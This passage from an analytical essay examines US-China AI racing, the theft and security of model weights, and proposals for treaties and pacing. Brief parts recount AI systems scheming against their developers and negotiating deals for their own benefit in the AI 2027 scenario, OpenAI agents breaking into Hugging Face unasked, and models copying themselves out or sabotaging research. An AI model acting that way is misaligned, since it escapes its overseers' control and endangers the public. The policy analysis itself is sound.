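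The American president retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because China has already moved much of its compute to a well-protected site. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan. By August, American diplomats are considering what an arms control treaty for AI might look like, but the government would rather increase its lead, and asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres. By then China has lost its last spy in OpenBrain and is two months behind. It now has good reason to want a treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats produce no agreement.

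In September, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that its newest model is working against the company, and they ask to shelve the model. The company's leaders are interested, but DeepCent is only two months behind, and a pause could let China take the lead.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites the scenario to illustrate how leaked weights can eliminate a careful developer's advantages and how the time for arms control shrinks as a race speeds up. The scenario also fits the idea that a follower becomes keener on a treaty when it can no longer steal. But a story can't be evidence for its own assumptions, and the forecasters themselves described everything after 2026 as much less grounded than what came before.

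Theft is also not the only obstacle to agreement in *AI 2027*. When the Americans ignore China's approaches in August, they already believe that their weights are well protected. In one of the scenario's two endings, OpenBrain slows down to make its models safer. By December 2027 it and its Chinese rival are level, and their security is so tight that cyberwarfare between them is deadlocked. China wants both sides to slow down, because OpenBrain now has five times as much compute. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international inspectorate, but reach no agreement. Neither government wants to appear to give in, and neither is convinced that technical checks would stop the other from cheating. They reach a deal only in July 2028, after a summit at which superhuman AI systems steer the negotiations on both sides.

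In the other ending, OpenBrain keeps racing, and in 2029 the two countries make a deal that their AI systems negotiated to benefit themselves. The resulting AI kills nearly everyone in 2030.

### What proposed treaties require of security

People who have designed agreements to limit AI generally want developers to protect their weights, but they disagree about whether developers should protect ideas too. Scher and colleagues propose a halt that would avoid part of the problem by stopping development before there are dangerous weights to steal. But inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips, which creates another risk of leaks. They list the possible loss of sensitive information and the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan.

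AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments agree to slow development, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. One of its supplements, the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, requires weights to be secure even against states, because leaked weights would greatly speed up covert projects and make misuse more likely. Neither would necessarily be fatal, but the plan treats this level of security as probably necessary once AI systems are as capable as the best human experts.

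The plan would instead make almost all methods public. The data centres where research takes place would be allowed to send out only about a megabyte per second in total, and a copy of everything they sent would be public. A thief who controlled the whole connection would need about five weeks to get three terabytes of weights out, in public view. A new training method, which may be only a few sentences long, would get out almost immediately.

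The AI Futures Project very roughly estimated the share of new methods that would leak to others under three versions of the plan, and noted that its members are not security experts.

| Version | Share of methods that leak |
|---|---|
| Almost all research is public | 67% |
| Researchers come and go, and auditors publish edited reports | 47% |
| Researchers stay on site and cannot communicate with the outside | 14% |

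It favors the first version, even though more methods would reach covert projects, because it treats bad regulation as a bigger risk than those projects. If outsiders can see the research, they can point out mistakes in a company's safety claims. The plan protects against leaks mainly by slowing the discovery of new methods.

Publishing the methods would also remove the incentive to race for them, since no company could keep a better one to itself. This is the shrinking-prize argument applied only to ideas. It makes sense to treat methods differently from trained models, because a covert project that has only the methods still needs enough chips to train a model, and inspectors might find the chips. Publication also differs from theft because everyone gets the same information and knows that the others have it.

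IFP, an American think tank, similarly recommended that the US government work on security and diplomacy at the same time. Government agencies would agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility, while diplomats would use the talks with China to prepare ways to verify an agreement. IFP also wants to preserve American leadership in AI, so its support for security does not depend on the talks succeeding.

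### Which thieves matter

One objection is that most thieves could do little with a stolen model. A LessWrong commenter thought that a small group would need hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of compute to do anything dangerous with one, and that this would be hard to hide. The commenter is probably right about AI research. Even in *AI 2027*, DeepCent works at only half of OpenBrain's pace with the stolen model, mainly because it has less compute. AI Lab Watch, a newsletter on AI companies' safety practices, estimated that AI systems that helped a company as much as making its employees ten times faster would speed up overall progress only about threefold, because compute matters more than labour.

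It is less clear for weapons. Another commenter pointed out that someone who wants a recipe for a biological weapon needs very little computing, and no longer needs the model once they have the recipe. At the running cost RAND reported in 2024, generating a hundred thousand tokens of instructions would cost under 50 cents. The first commenter replied that such misuse was a much smaller danger than AI itself killing everyone, and that some earlier harm might even rally people to stop development.

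Terrorists would not join an agreement, and the danger they pose may give large states something to agree on. Some strategists who expect the superpowers to restrain each other by threatening sabotage still want all countries to keep model weights away from terrorists, as countries do with the ingredients of nuclear and chemical weapons.

Large states may therefore be the only thieves that matter for a pause. A pause already needs the consent of China, the most capable of them, so if China steals an American model, the number of governments that have to agree stays the same. The argument that theft adds parties to an agreement applies mainly to third countries and to anyone who buys a copy from the thief. Some of those countries would struggle to use a stolen model. In *AI 2027*, Russia also tries to steal Agent-2 and fails, and the methods its spies do obtain are of little use without a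 major AI project of its own. The arguments about lost time, hidden copies and breakout still apply when China is the only thief.

Followers can also catch up without stealing weights, which limits what security can achieve. Abiri noted that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems had shrunk from nine to two percent in thirteen months, and concluded that countries should not give up safety rules for a lead that disappears so quickly. The LessWrong commenter assumed that a follower without the weights would need at least 12 months to build a similar system. If it needs only seven, the average Chinese lag that Mahmood cited, the leader's shortest planning time without a theft is 17 months rather than 22. That is still longer than the 10 months with a theft, and the lag might be longer if Chinese developers could not train on American models' outputs.

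## What a developer or state with a secure lead would do with it

The extra months that security gives a leader help only if the leader uses them to be careful or to negotiate. People who worry about the effects of better security at AI companies think a leader whose work is safe from theft would do neither, and would press ahead without cooperating with its rivals.

A secure leader has three options. It can keep racing and try to make its lead permanent, slow down by itself and use part of its lead to work on safety, or offer the follower a deal while it is still ahead. Most people who want a secure lead say they want it at least partly to make slowing down or a deal possible, so much of the disagreement is about whether a leader would really choose either.

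### Locking down the labs

In 2024, Aschenbrenner called for tighter security at American AI developers so that the United States would keep its lead. He thought the methods they were about to discover could help as much as having 10 to 100 times the compute, and that key ones would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. His proposals included data centres with no outside connection and the physical security of a military base, close vetting of researchers, and constant break-in tests by the National Security Agency.

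Security measures against theft slow research down. In Aschenbrenner's example, a company that accepted a 10 percent slowdown on its own would fall behind its American competitors by a little over a month of progress each year, so no company wants to go first. He thought the slowdown was an easy choice for the United States, because research at 90 percent speed with an intact lead is better than research at full speed that China can steal.

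A leader that neglected security would face a worse choice later. It might be on the verge of superintelligence but years away from being able to protect it. It could then press ahead and in effect hand the result to China, or wait until it was secure and risk losing its lead.

A secure leader escapes this dilemma and can be careful for a while. But Aschenbrenner wanted the lead both to keep democracies ahead of authoritarian states and to leave room for safety. These aims conflict, because each month the leader spends on safety shortens its lead over China by a month.

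Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) made a similar case for keeping China behind. Anthropic thought that tighter limits on chips and a crackdown on distillation could lock in an American lead of 12 to 24 months, and it imagined the year 2028 with and without that lead. In the scenario without it, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic expected a race this close to push companies in both countries to release models before testing them properly, and to make governments reluctant to regulate. In the scenario with the lead, China does not match American developers' 2028 models until 2029 or 2030.

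Anthropic expected the United States and its allies to use the time this lead gave them to set the rules for advanced AI, sell American AI to most of the world, secure their networks and deter aggression. It also expected the lead to give the United States leverage over China on AI governance and trade, and thought that safety talks with China were most likely to succeed when the United States was far ahead.

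In this scenario, though, the American lead is still growing in 2028. The developers have time to be careful, but nothing in the scenario shows them slowing down. The scenario most resembles continued racing, in the hope that it leads to some cooperation from China.

Critics thought Anthropic was too sure of this. The newsletter ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compared the company's beliefs about China to religious doctrine, held without regard for contrary evidence. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed that the United States could not just stop while China continued, but asked how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. If a follower that sees itself falling hopelessly behind turns to sabotage, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expected, the leader will have less time to act than the length of its lead suggests.

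### The calls for pacing

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that stopping AI or even slowing it substantially was untenable. He argued that if companies in democratic countries slowed down, "authoritarian countries would simply keep going". AI was too valuable to them, and he saw no way to enforce an agreement. One reader wondered how anyone could know this before a group of countries had seriously tried to negotiate a slowdown.

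On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on developers to improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). His second was that over the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

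Amodei did not want developers to stop training models. He wanted them to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access that its employees have.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
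3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and they can verify compliance.

The heads of rival companies, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, quickly agreed on the need for a slower pace, according to *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026). More than 1,100 employees of leading developers signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief.

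Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, called this the first unilateral commitment of its kind by an AI developer, but a modest one. It lets outsiders see what the company is doing but does not by itself slow that work.

Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still thought that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build it first. He wrote that the United States should seek to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

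### How much of a lead there is to spend

Amodei thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used it for safety research. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he suggested that a country two years ahead might spend six months of its lead making its own AI safe.

If the leader and the follower would otherwise progress at the same speed, the leader can delay by the full length of its lead before the follower catches up.

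| Lead over China | Delay if the leader spends a quarter of it | Delay if the leader spends all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months, the average since 2023 | Under 2 months | 7 months |
| 12 months, the low end of Anthropic's goal | 3 months | 12 months |
| 24 months, the high end of Anthropic's goal | 6 months | 24 months |

A delay of one or two years would use up the whole lead that Anthropic hopes for, and the United States doesn't have that lead yet. To delay that long and lose only a quarter of its lead, a country would have to be four to eight years ahead. Yet Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing could provide the time without sacrificing the American lead. This is possible only if China slows down too, or if American developers are so much faster that they can slow down and stay ahead.

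The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) considered this a more important advantage than a few months' lead in research. He estimated that, if their models were equally capable, a leading American developer with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart could do research about 1.9 times as fast.

Suppose critical capabilities are a year away at full speed. If the American developer slowed to its counterpart's pace, it would reach them in about 23 months and keep the same lead. That pace would take only about 29 percent of its compute, leaving the rest for safety, security and customers. If it instead spent twice as much compute on research as its counterpart, it would move about 1.4 times as fast, so its lead would grow, and it would still have more than two-fifths of its compute left. This is the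 best case for slowing down alone, because the leader gains nearly a year without giving up any of its lead.

How a leader would use its lead depends on whether the follower can steal its models or methods. Parrack called the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can copy these overnight, and wanted to use the time gained by pacing to secure the labs. Aschenbrenner put security first, so that the leader would have time to be careful. A developer that slows down before it is secure risks theft in the meantime, but one that waits for security before slowing down may never achieve either, since racing leaves little time for security.

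Compute alone may not keep the United States ahead. If American developers could do research almost twice as fast, the gap should widen, but China has stayed within months of them. Anthropic blamed this on smuggled chips, Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, and distillation. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had dominated the recent growth in capability, though compute remained perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A rival that steals the algorithms gets much of what the leader's extra compute produced.

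Leaks can also make it easier for a leader to slow down, because a follower that relies on the leader's ideas slows down when the leader does, as in Gan's example. But security gives a leader that keeps working the chance to build a longer lead, because it cuts the follower off from those ideas earlier.

Whether a year or two is enough depends on how hard it is to make superintelligent AI safe. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Nobody expects the United States to have a lead that long. If Lifland is right, a secure leader that slows down alone will either run out of time or have to take the risk anyway, so it will need a deal with China.

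### Offering China a deal

Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, wanted the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it was serious. Lifland then wanted it to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and to resume research only if that failed and China seemed determined to race regardless. Even then, it would go as slowly as it could without losing. Anthropic's 2028 paper reverses this order, putting the lead before the talks.

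In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib write that China would never agree to a pacing deal that left it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling to get a deal that binds both sides.

Some people in China seem to think about second place in this way. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), a columnist recalled telling a counterpart in Beijing that the Cold War superpowers had slowly learned to coordinate on nuclear weapons. The counterpart replied that the Soviets had come out of it badly. One remark isn't much evidence, but Chinese experts said something similar in public. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quoted them in the state newspaper Global Times as believing that Americans who wanted to slow down and those who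 did not shared the aim of containing China.

Pacing leaves China second if the two sides limit how fast each may improve its models, because the follower then stays the same distance behind for as long as the agreement lasts. The September plan would set this kind of limit, which suits the leader. If the agreement instead capped how capable any model may be, the leader would stop at the cap and the follower would catch up. China would find a cap easier to accept, but the United States would have to give up its lead and would want to be very sure that China could not then break out of the agreement.

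The United States would not need to offer China parity if it could use throttling to make refusal harmful enough to China. The obvious target is the supply of chips and chipmaking machines. Anthropic cited an analysis which found that China's Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. According to another estimate, stronger restrictions would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

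The United States could threaten to cut off chips even without a secure lead in models. If its labs leaked everything, a country that stole a model would still need chips to run it. But the United States would need to secure the supply of chips, which also leaks. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The Financial Times reported that the Chinese technology companies Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres.

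Security affects how long the threat to throttle China's chip supply stays useful. Throttling works gradually, because the chips China already has keep running. A follower a year or more behind would feel the shortage long before it reached the most dangerous capabilities. A follower that had just stolen a model able to automate AI research might reach those capabilities before the shortage took effect, and would have a strong reason to hurry.

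A threat also works only if it comes with a promise to stop once the other side agrees. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, and Amodei wants it to keep doing so while the two countries talk. If the restrictions stay in place whatever China does, signing an agreement won't improve China's access to chips. The United States can then only threaten to tighten the restrictions or offer to slow down itself. Lifting some of them would be a more attractive offer, but it would reduce the compute advantage that Parrack relies on to make pacing feasible.

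In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had proposed another kind of offer, in which a coalition of democracies would share chips among themselves and deny them to everyone else. The coalition would gradually make membership more attractive, and ideally the whole world would eventually join. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression. Since Anthropic accuses the Chinese Communist Party of already using AI to censor speech and repress dissidents, China could join only by changing how it governs. The offer seems better suited to undecided countries than to China, the follower whose consent a pause most needs.

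### What leaders have done with their leads

No AI developer or state has yet had a lead that was both long and secure, so nobody can directly test whether its holder would use it to be more cautious. The leads that companies and governments have had were short and insecure, but they are still some evidence of what leaders do when they could wait without falling behind.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. In April 2026 it gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws. Firefox, one of those partners, fixed more flaws in a month with the model's help than in all of 2025. A company that holds back such a model gives up sales but can still use it for its own research, so holding it back protects the public from misuse without necessarily slowing development.

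Forced pauses, failed training runs and a release cancelled over safety concerns also delayed OpenAI, by weeks to months on Parrack's account. OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. But it paused after things had gone wrong, which is different from a leader deciding beforehand to use its lead for safety. Parrack was more hopeful, concluding that OpenAI might have lost no time overall by moving at a steadier pace, because it would have avoided the setbacks.

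Amodei's change of mind may be the most telling case. In January he called a substantial slowdown untenable, and by September he was asking for one. The American lead was still only a few months, and the labs were still not secure against states. The reasons he gave were that AI was advancing faster and that it had caused a frightening incident. He did not give theft as a reason. So fear of the technology made a leader want to slow down without the long, secure lead that Anthropic had called for in May or the pressure from thieves that the shrinking-prize argument relies on.

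According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic thought that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced developers in several countries to agree. A company in Anthropic's position has American rivals close behind it, so its lead over China does not protect it if it slows down alone. A government can bind all the American developers, so it has more freedom to use a national lead.

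So far, the American government has shown little wish to slow its companies down. Qi reported that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, ruled out a moratorium because the country would lose its edge over China, and said that AI companies could regulate themselves. Bessent wanted to hold the companies accountable but also stressed staying ahead of China. Officials who will not slow development when their lead is short might do so when it is longer, as Anthropic and Aschenbrenner hope. They might also feel no safer two years ahead than they did six months ahead, particularly if they believe Amodei's comparison of a country three years behind in AI to an army with medieval swords facing Second World War marines. The obvious precedent is the four-year American monopoly on atomic weapons, which produced no agreement to control them.

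### Who gains from a slower pace

Critics noted that the September calls came from the leading companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the dangers of AI worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf also doubted that outside evaluators would achieve much. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors are backed by the threat of serious government penalties.

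*How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (Global Times, 2026) went further and accused the American companies of using safety to protect their market dominance. It noted that they were still adding computing power and preparing new models while calling for a slowdown. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with its own reasons for opposing limits on Chinese companies, but Americans made the same charge. The AI Daily Brief listed regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves, among the first criticisms of the employees' statement. Others asked why the industry needed Washington to stop work it could stop itself.

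The industry can answer the last point, since a company that stops alone mostly loses its place to a competitor. The charge about dominance is harder to answer. A limit on the rate of progress keeps the companies in their current order, and Amodei himself presented it as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage. Rules against distillation take away one of the cheapest ways for a smaller developer to catch up. If governments adopt both, a company that is ahead when the rules take effect will probably stay ahead.

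Some of Anthropic's other proposals would burden the leading developers most. Anthropic wants mandatory testing for models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, and wants the government to be able to block their release. Smaller developers would not be subject to these rules until they neared the frontier. Strong security standards would also be expensive, though a large company can bear the expense more easily than a small one.

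The same rule can make AI safer and protect the company that proposed it, so a leader's self-interest doesn't show that pacing is a bad idea, but it does give others reason to look closely at the terms. A cap on model capabilities would let smaller companies and China catch up with the leader. A leader that accepted a cap would be giving up its lead for the sake of caution, and none of the companies calling for a slower pace has yet offered to do that.

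## Whether a leading developer can be secured, and whether the exposure is mutual

A leading developer can use its lead for safety work or as leverage in bargaining only if it can keep that lead. If nobody can protect a model from a major state, no leader is secure, and how a secure leader would behave hardly matters. If only one side can protect its models, or only one side has anything worth stealing, the exposure is not mutual and the shrinking-prize argument is much weaker.

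### Five levels of security

Most discussions of how well an AI developer is secured use a scale that RAND drew up in 2024 after interviewing 32 experts on security and AI. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker that a system at that level could probably stop. The table's measures for levels one to four are RAND's examples. Those for level five come from *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft that security staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies helped shape.

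| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| 2 | Professionals who attack opportunistically | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few people with access to the weights, and only through software that makes copying hard |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
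| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A research network with no outside connection, intensive vetting of staff |

RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, up to a military takeover of the building. Eight of them are probably beyond criminals and insiders but within reach of states. RAND's security levels four and five differ mainly in how badly the attacking state wants the model. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* suggests that level four might be enough for a company ranked 400th on China's list of targets. The leading AI companies should expect to be much nearer the top.

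Thiergart and colleagues designed level five to defend against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts who are years ahead of published knowledge, and who can spend years and up to $1 billion. The weights would sit in enclaves inside the disconnected network. Each enclave would be in a single building and run only tested and signed code. A physical limit on outgoing data would keep the weights in even if every other defence failed. Transfers too large for that limit would have to travel on encrypted drives, which may make it impossible to train one model across several sites. The buildings would need shielding against stray radio signals, and staff would work in pairs in the most sensitive areas.

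Some of what level five needs does not exist yet. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the host computer's processor to keep data private, and chipmakers do not promise protection against physical attacks. Nobody has a dependable way to spot training data that a skilled attacker has doctored. Thiergart and colleagues were also unsure whether a private company could vet its staff well enough without government help.

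### Where the leading developers stand

AI companies do not announce their level, so the estimates are informed guesses. The 2024 talk put most of them between levels two and three. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, thought most were finishing level two and getting solidly to level three, though a few might have been starting on level four and some were much lower. In 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* described the leading companies as broadly at level three. If these guesses are right, the companies have risen less than one level in two years.

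AI developers' public security commitments also mostly do not extend to theft by states. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic's security standard covered theft by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, its own employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard against theft by states, especially if AI progress sped up dramatically. Other developers had made no public security commitments, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

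The 2024 talk cited RAND's suggestion that the research needed for level five might take up to five years, or until 2029. The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group behind the draft standard, is aiming for 2028 or 2029, so the expected date has hardly moved. But the task force only wants developers to be able to reach level five within six months of deciding to, and they may never decide to. Even to have that option, they would have to order the hardware and plan the buildings years earlier. The speaker in the 2024 talk guessed that level five would cost about a third of an AI company's budget, and expected that some companies would not pay it even if others did.

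Isolation would also slow the safety research that supporters of a secure lead want time for, since much of that research consists of experiments on the newest models.

The main customer Thiergart and colleagues had in mind was a developer about to fully automate AI research. They noted that OpenAI expected to have automated researchers by 2028. If that date and the projected date for the security measures both hold, the measures will be ready at about the same time as the model most worth stealing, or a year after it.

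### Whether extreme security will come, and when

The example of the thief with a fifth of its rival's compute comes from a LessWrong thread. tlevin, who works for a funder of AI safety projects, had proposed that any developer with a model able to speed up research dramatically should be open about it and keep it from being stolen. habryka, one of the site's developers, doubted that theft could be prevented, because practically nothing that runs on modern computers is safe from state hackers. habryka expected the weights to be unsafe too unless someone made a heroic effort, and wrote that protecting them would be "an unprecedented achievement in computer security".

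Another commenter replied that a developer would eventually have extreme security, and that the question was when. The same commenter had imagined China stealing a model that speeds up research tenfold, shortly before the US government secures the company that built it. In this scenario, the two countries then race with nearly equal models but unequal supplies of chips.

The two commenters may disagree less than they appear to, because tightening security just after a theft is no better for the leader than not tightening it at all. Suppose a developer waits until it has the model that speeds up research tenfold before deciding to move to level-five security. Six months at that pace equals five years of ordinary research, and a thief could take any of it. A state that expects the upgrade also has a reason to steal before it happens. Banerjee pointed out that a thief might get only one chance,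 because the victim would tighten its security afterwards, although poor security might allow many.

habryka's pessimism had limits. It applied to anything that needs an internet connection or that thousands of people must be able to reach, and habryka thought both were likely for weights in commercial use. The level-five design removes both conditions. It also makes it hard to sell anything, and Thiergart was unsure whether a level-five developer could let customers use its models at all. Thiergart and colleagues expected this to matter less as companies came to earn more from the research their models do internally than from serving them to customers. A company could then keep its best model in the vault and sell a weaker one that states can steal.

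Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, made the most detailed case that a developer can protect its model weights from theft. The weights are huge, and almost nobody who uses a model needs access to the file itself, even at the company that built it. Engineers can therefore let questions and answers through while limiting other outgoing data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a scheme of this kind, meant to increase the time needed to extract the weights from minutes or hours to days or years.

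Brundage compared model weights to nuclear weapons, which nobody has stolen and used against New York or San Francisco, and to the cryptographic keys that secure the internet. The comparison with keys is encouraging because they protect a system that billions of people use. Weights are harder to isolate, though, because a model that does research has to run on thousands of chips day and night, while a master key can stay offline in a safe most of the time. The nuclear comparison is also imperfect, because the owner of a stolen warhead can see that it is missing, but a developer may not notice that its weights have been copied.

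RAND's experts disagreed just as widely. Some thought the level-three measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They agreed much more about what criminals can do than about what states can, so a single expert's confidence about states is weak evidence.

People on both sides are more pessimistic about protecting algorithmic secrets. Brundage suspected it would cost too much to protect a large fraction of them, and the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* calls level-five protection for them "incredibly difficult". So the most a leading developer seems able to achieve before the end of the decade is to secure its best weights while still leaking algorithmic secrets.

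### What thieves are known to have taken

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights up to December 2025. RAND had earlier counted one, or arguably two, leaks of leading models, citing cases at Meta and the French developer Mistral.

This record is weak evidence that weights are safe. Many of RAND's national security experts said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. The speaker in 2024 said the same of American operations. Most targets on leaked National Security Agency lists never appeared in any public report of an attack. The speaker expected states had already stolen weights from AI companies, and thought this was not yet a catastrophe only because the models were not dangerous enough.

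The known breaches mostly involve things other than model weights. According to Thiergart, the engineer Linwei Ding left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic released it to selected partners. Such access is less valuable than the weights, because the developer can cut it off, but it still defeats the purpose of a restricted release.

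Such a theft can take little skill. According to the speaker in 2024, a hacking group called Lapsus$ stole source code from the chipmaker Nvidia in 2022, along with 71,000 employee usernames and passwords, and also took some of Microsoft's source code. The group got in by tricking people and did not need any previously unknown software flaws.

These intruders used an employee's position or a contractor's access, or tricked staff, and none needed to defeat the defences around the weights. They reached documents, source code, passwords and a running model, which fits the view that a developer loses its ideas well before it loses its weights. Lohn (2026), in testimony to a US government commission on China, described American AI companies as relative upstarts with little experience of sophisticated espionage, whose business often depends on giving access to enormous numbers of people. That makes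 the outer layers hard to secure, even for a company that guards the weights well.

### How AI changes attack and defence

Models can now find previously unknown flaws in software. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), testimony from an industry body, described the latest models as continuing a long trend rather than marking a sudden jump. On one difficult test of software engineering, the best scores rose from about 60 percent at the start of 2025 to about 80 percent a year later, and Mythos scored 93 percent.

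In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expected AI to strengthen less well-resourced attackers in particular. RAND defines its security levels by the attackers they are meant to stop, so as attackers improve, a company has to improve its security too, perhaps fairly quickly, just to stay at level three.

Defenders get the same tools, and a leading developer gets the best ones first. It can search its own code for flaws using a model that nobody outside the company has. Models can also help write computer-checked mathematical proofs that a program is free of certain kinds of error. These proofs are most practical for small, simple programs, and the level-five enclaves are supposed to contain as little software as possible. Security around the weights could therefore improve even while the rest of the company becomes easier to attack.

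However, proving that a program works correctly will not stop a bribed engineer or reveal that someone tampered with a chip on its way to the data centre. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* projected that securing facilities and hardware supply chains would take years, and AI can do little to speed up physical construction.

The developer's own models are also a new kind of insider. Thiergart and colleagues noted that a misaligned model might try to copy itself out of the developer's systems or sabotage research, but they left measures specific to these threats for a later version of the standard. The worry became plausible after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

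### Who can steal from whom

American agencies do not publish what they can reach inside Chinese AI companies, so the public evidence is indirect. RAND cited press reports that US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011 and planned to place millions of implants in other people's equipment. It also cited reports that the Pentagon's budget for cyber operations was at least $3.7 billion in 2020. Brundage noted that the United States and Israel sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment complex at Natanz despite Iran's serious efforts to protect it. Agencies that could do that can probably get into a commercial AI developer. China's capacity is at least as large by headcount, since the head of the FBI implied in 2023 that it had more than 175,000 hackers.

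The two countries differ much more in what they would gain from stealing the other's models. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* explains why China would want American models that are still in testing, or that companies use only for their own research. These models are likely to be better than anything on sale, and China could put them to military use. An American spy who stole the Chinese equivalent would usually get something weaker than what American companies already had.

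Often there would be nothing to steal, because the developer already publishes its models' weights, as Moonshot AI does with Kimi. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, a serious obstacle for a hobbyist but not for an American company. A developer that gives its weights away has little to lose from theft, and so no reason to sign an agreement just to prevent it.

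Chinese developers keep some things private. Alibaba has published the weights of many of its models, but not those of Qwen3-Max, which it released in 2025. Even a company that eventually publishes every model has sole access to each one before its release. Chinese developers have also had to manage with fewer chips, so their unpublished training methods might interest American companies more than their weights would. But the US government could not easily steal these methods and give them to American companies, because in 2015 it persuaded China to agree that neither government would steal trade secrets online to help its own companies.

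The risk of sabotage is more evenly shared than the risk of theft. Thiergart argued that American developers would need strong security even if China caught up and published its models, because each side would have a growing incentive to disrupt the other as AI research became automated. A developer that lost weeks or months at that point might never recover. Publishing its weights would not protect a Chinese company from sabotage.

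For theft, today's gap can be misleading. The incentive to race depends partly on what the United States could take if China were ahead, and that is a different question from whether China's current models are worth taking. Suppose again that being alone ahead is worth 100, being level 50 and being alone behind 0. Let q be the chance that China steals the winning model if the United States wins, and r the chance that the United States gets it if China wins. Each side's gain from winning is then:

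100 − 50q − 50r

If q is 70 percent, the gain is 65 when the United States can steal nothing and 30 when it can steal as effectively as China. The gain falls to 15 if China would publish its weights even when ahead (r = 1), because the United States could then download the winning model for free and would have little reason to hurry.

A Chinese developer that took the lead would probably stop publishing its models, and the United States would be left with whatever its spies could get. A developer gives up much more by publishing when it has something nobody else has than when it is behind and wants users. *Sovereign by necessity?* advises countries that depend on open models to keep their own copies, because they cannot count on continued access. So r is likely to be well below 1 but well above zero, and the exposure is more mutual than the present flow of models suggests.

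The exposure would become less mutual if American developers reached level five and Chinese ones did not. With q at zero and r at 70 percent, the gain from winning returns to 65 for both countries. China could no longer catch up by theft if it lost, so the United States would have more to gain from winning and China would have more to fear from losing.

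## How theft changes the bargain between leader and follower

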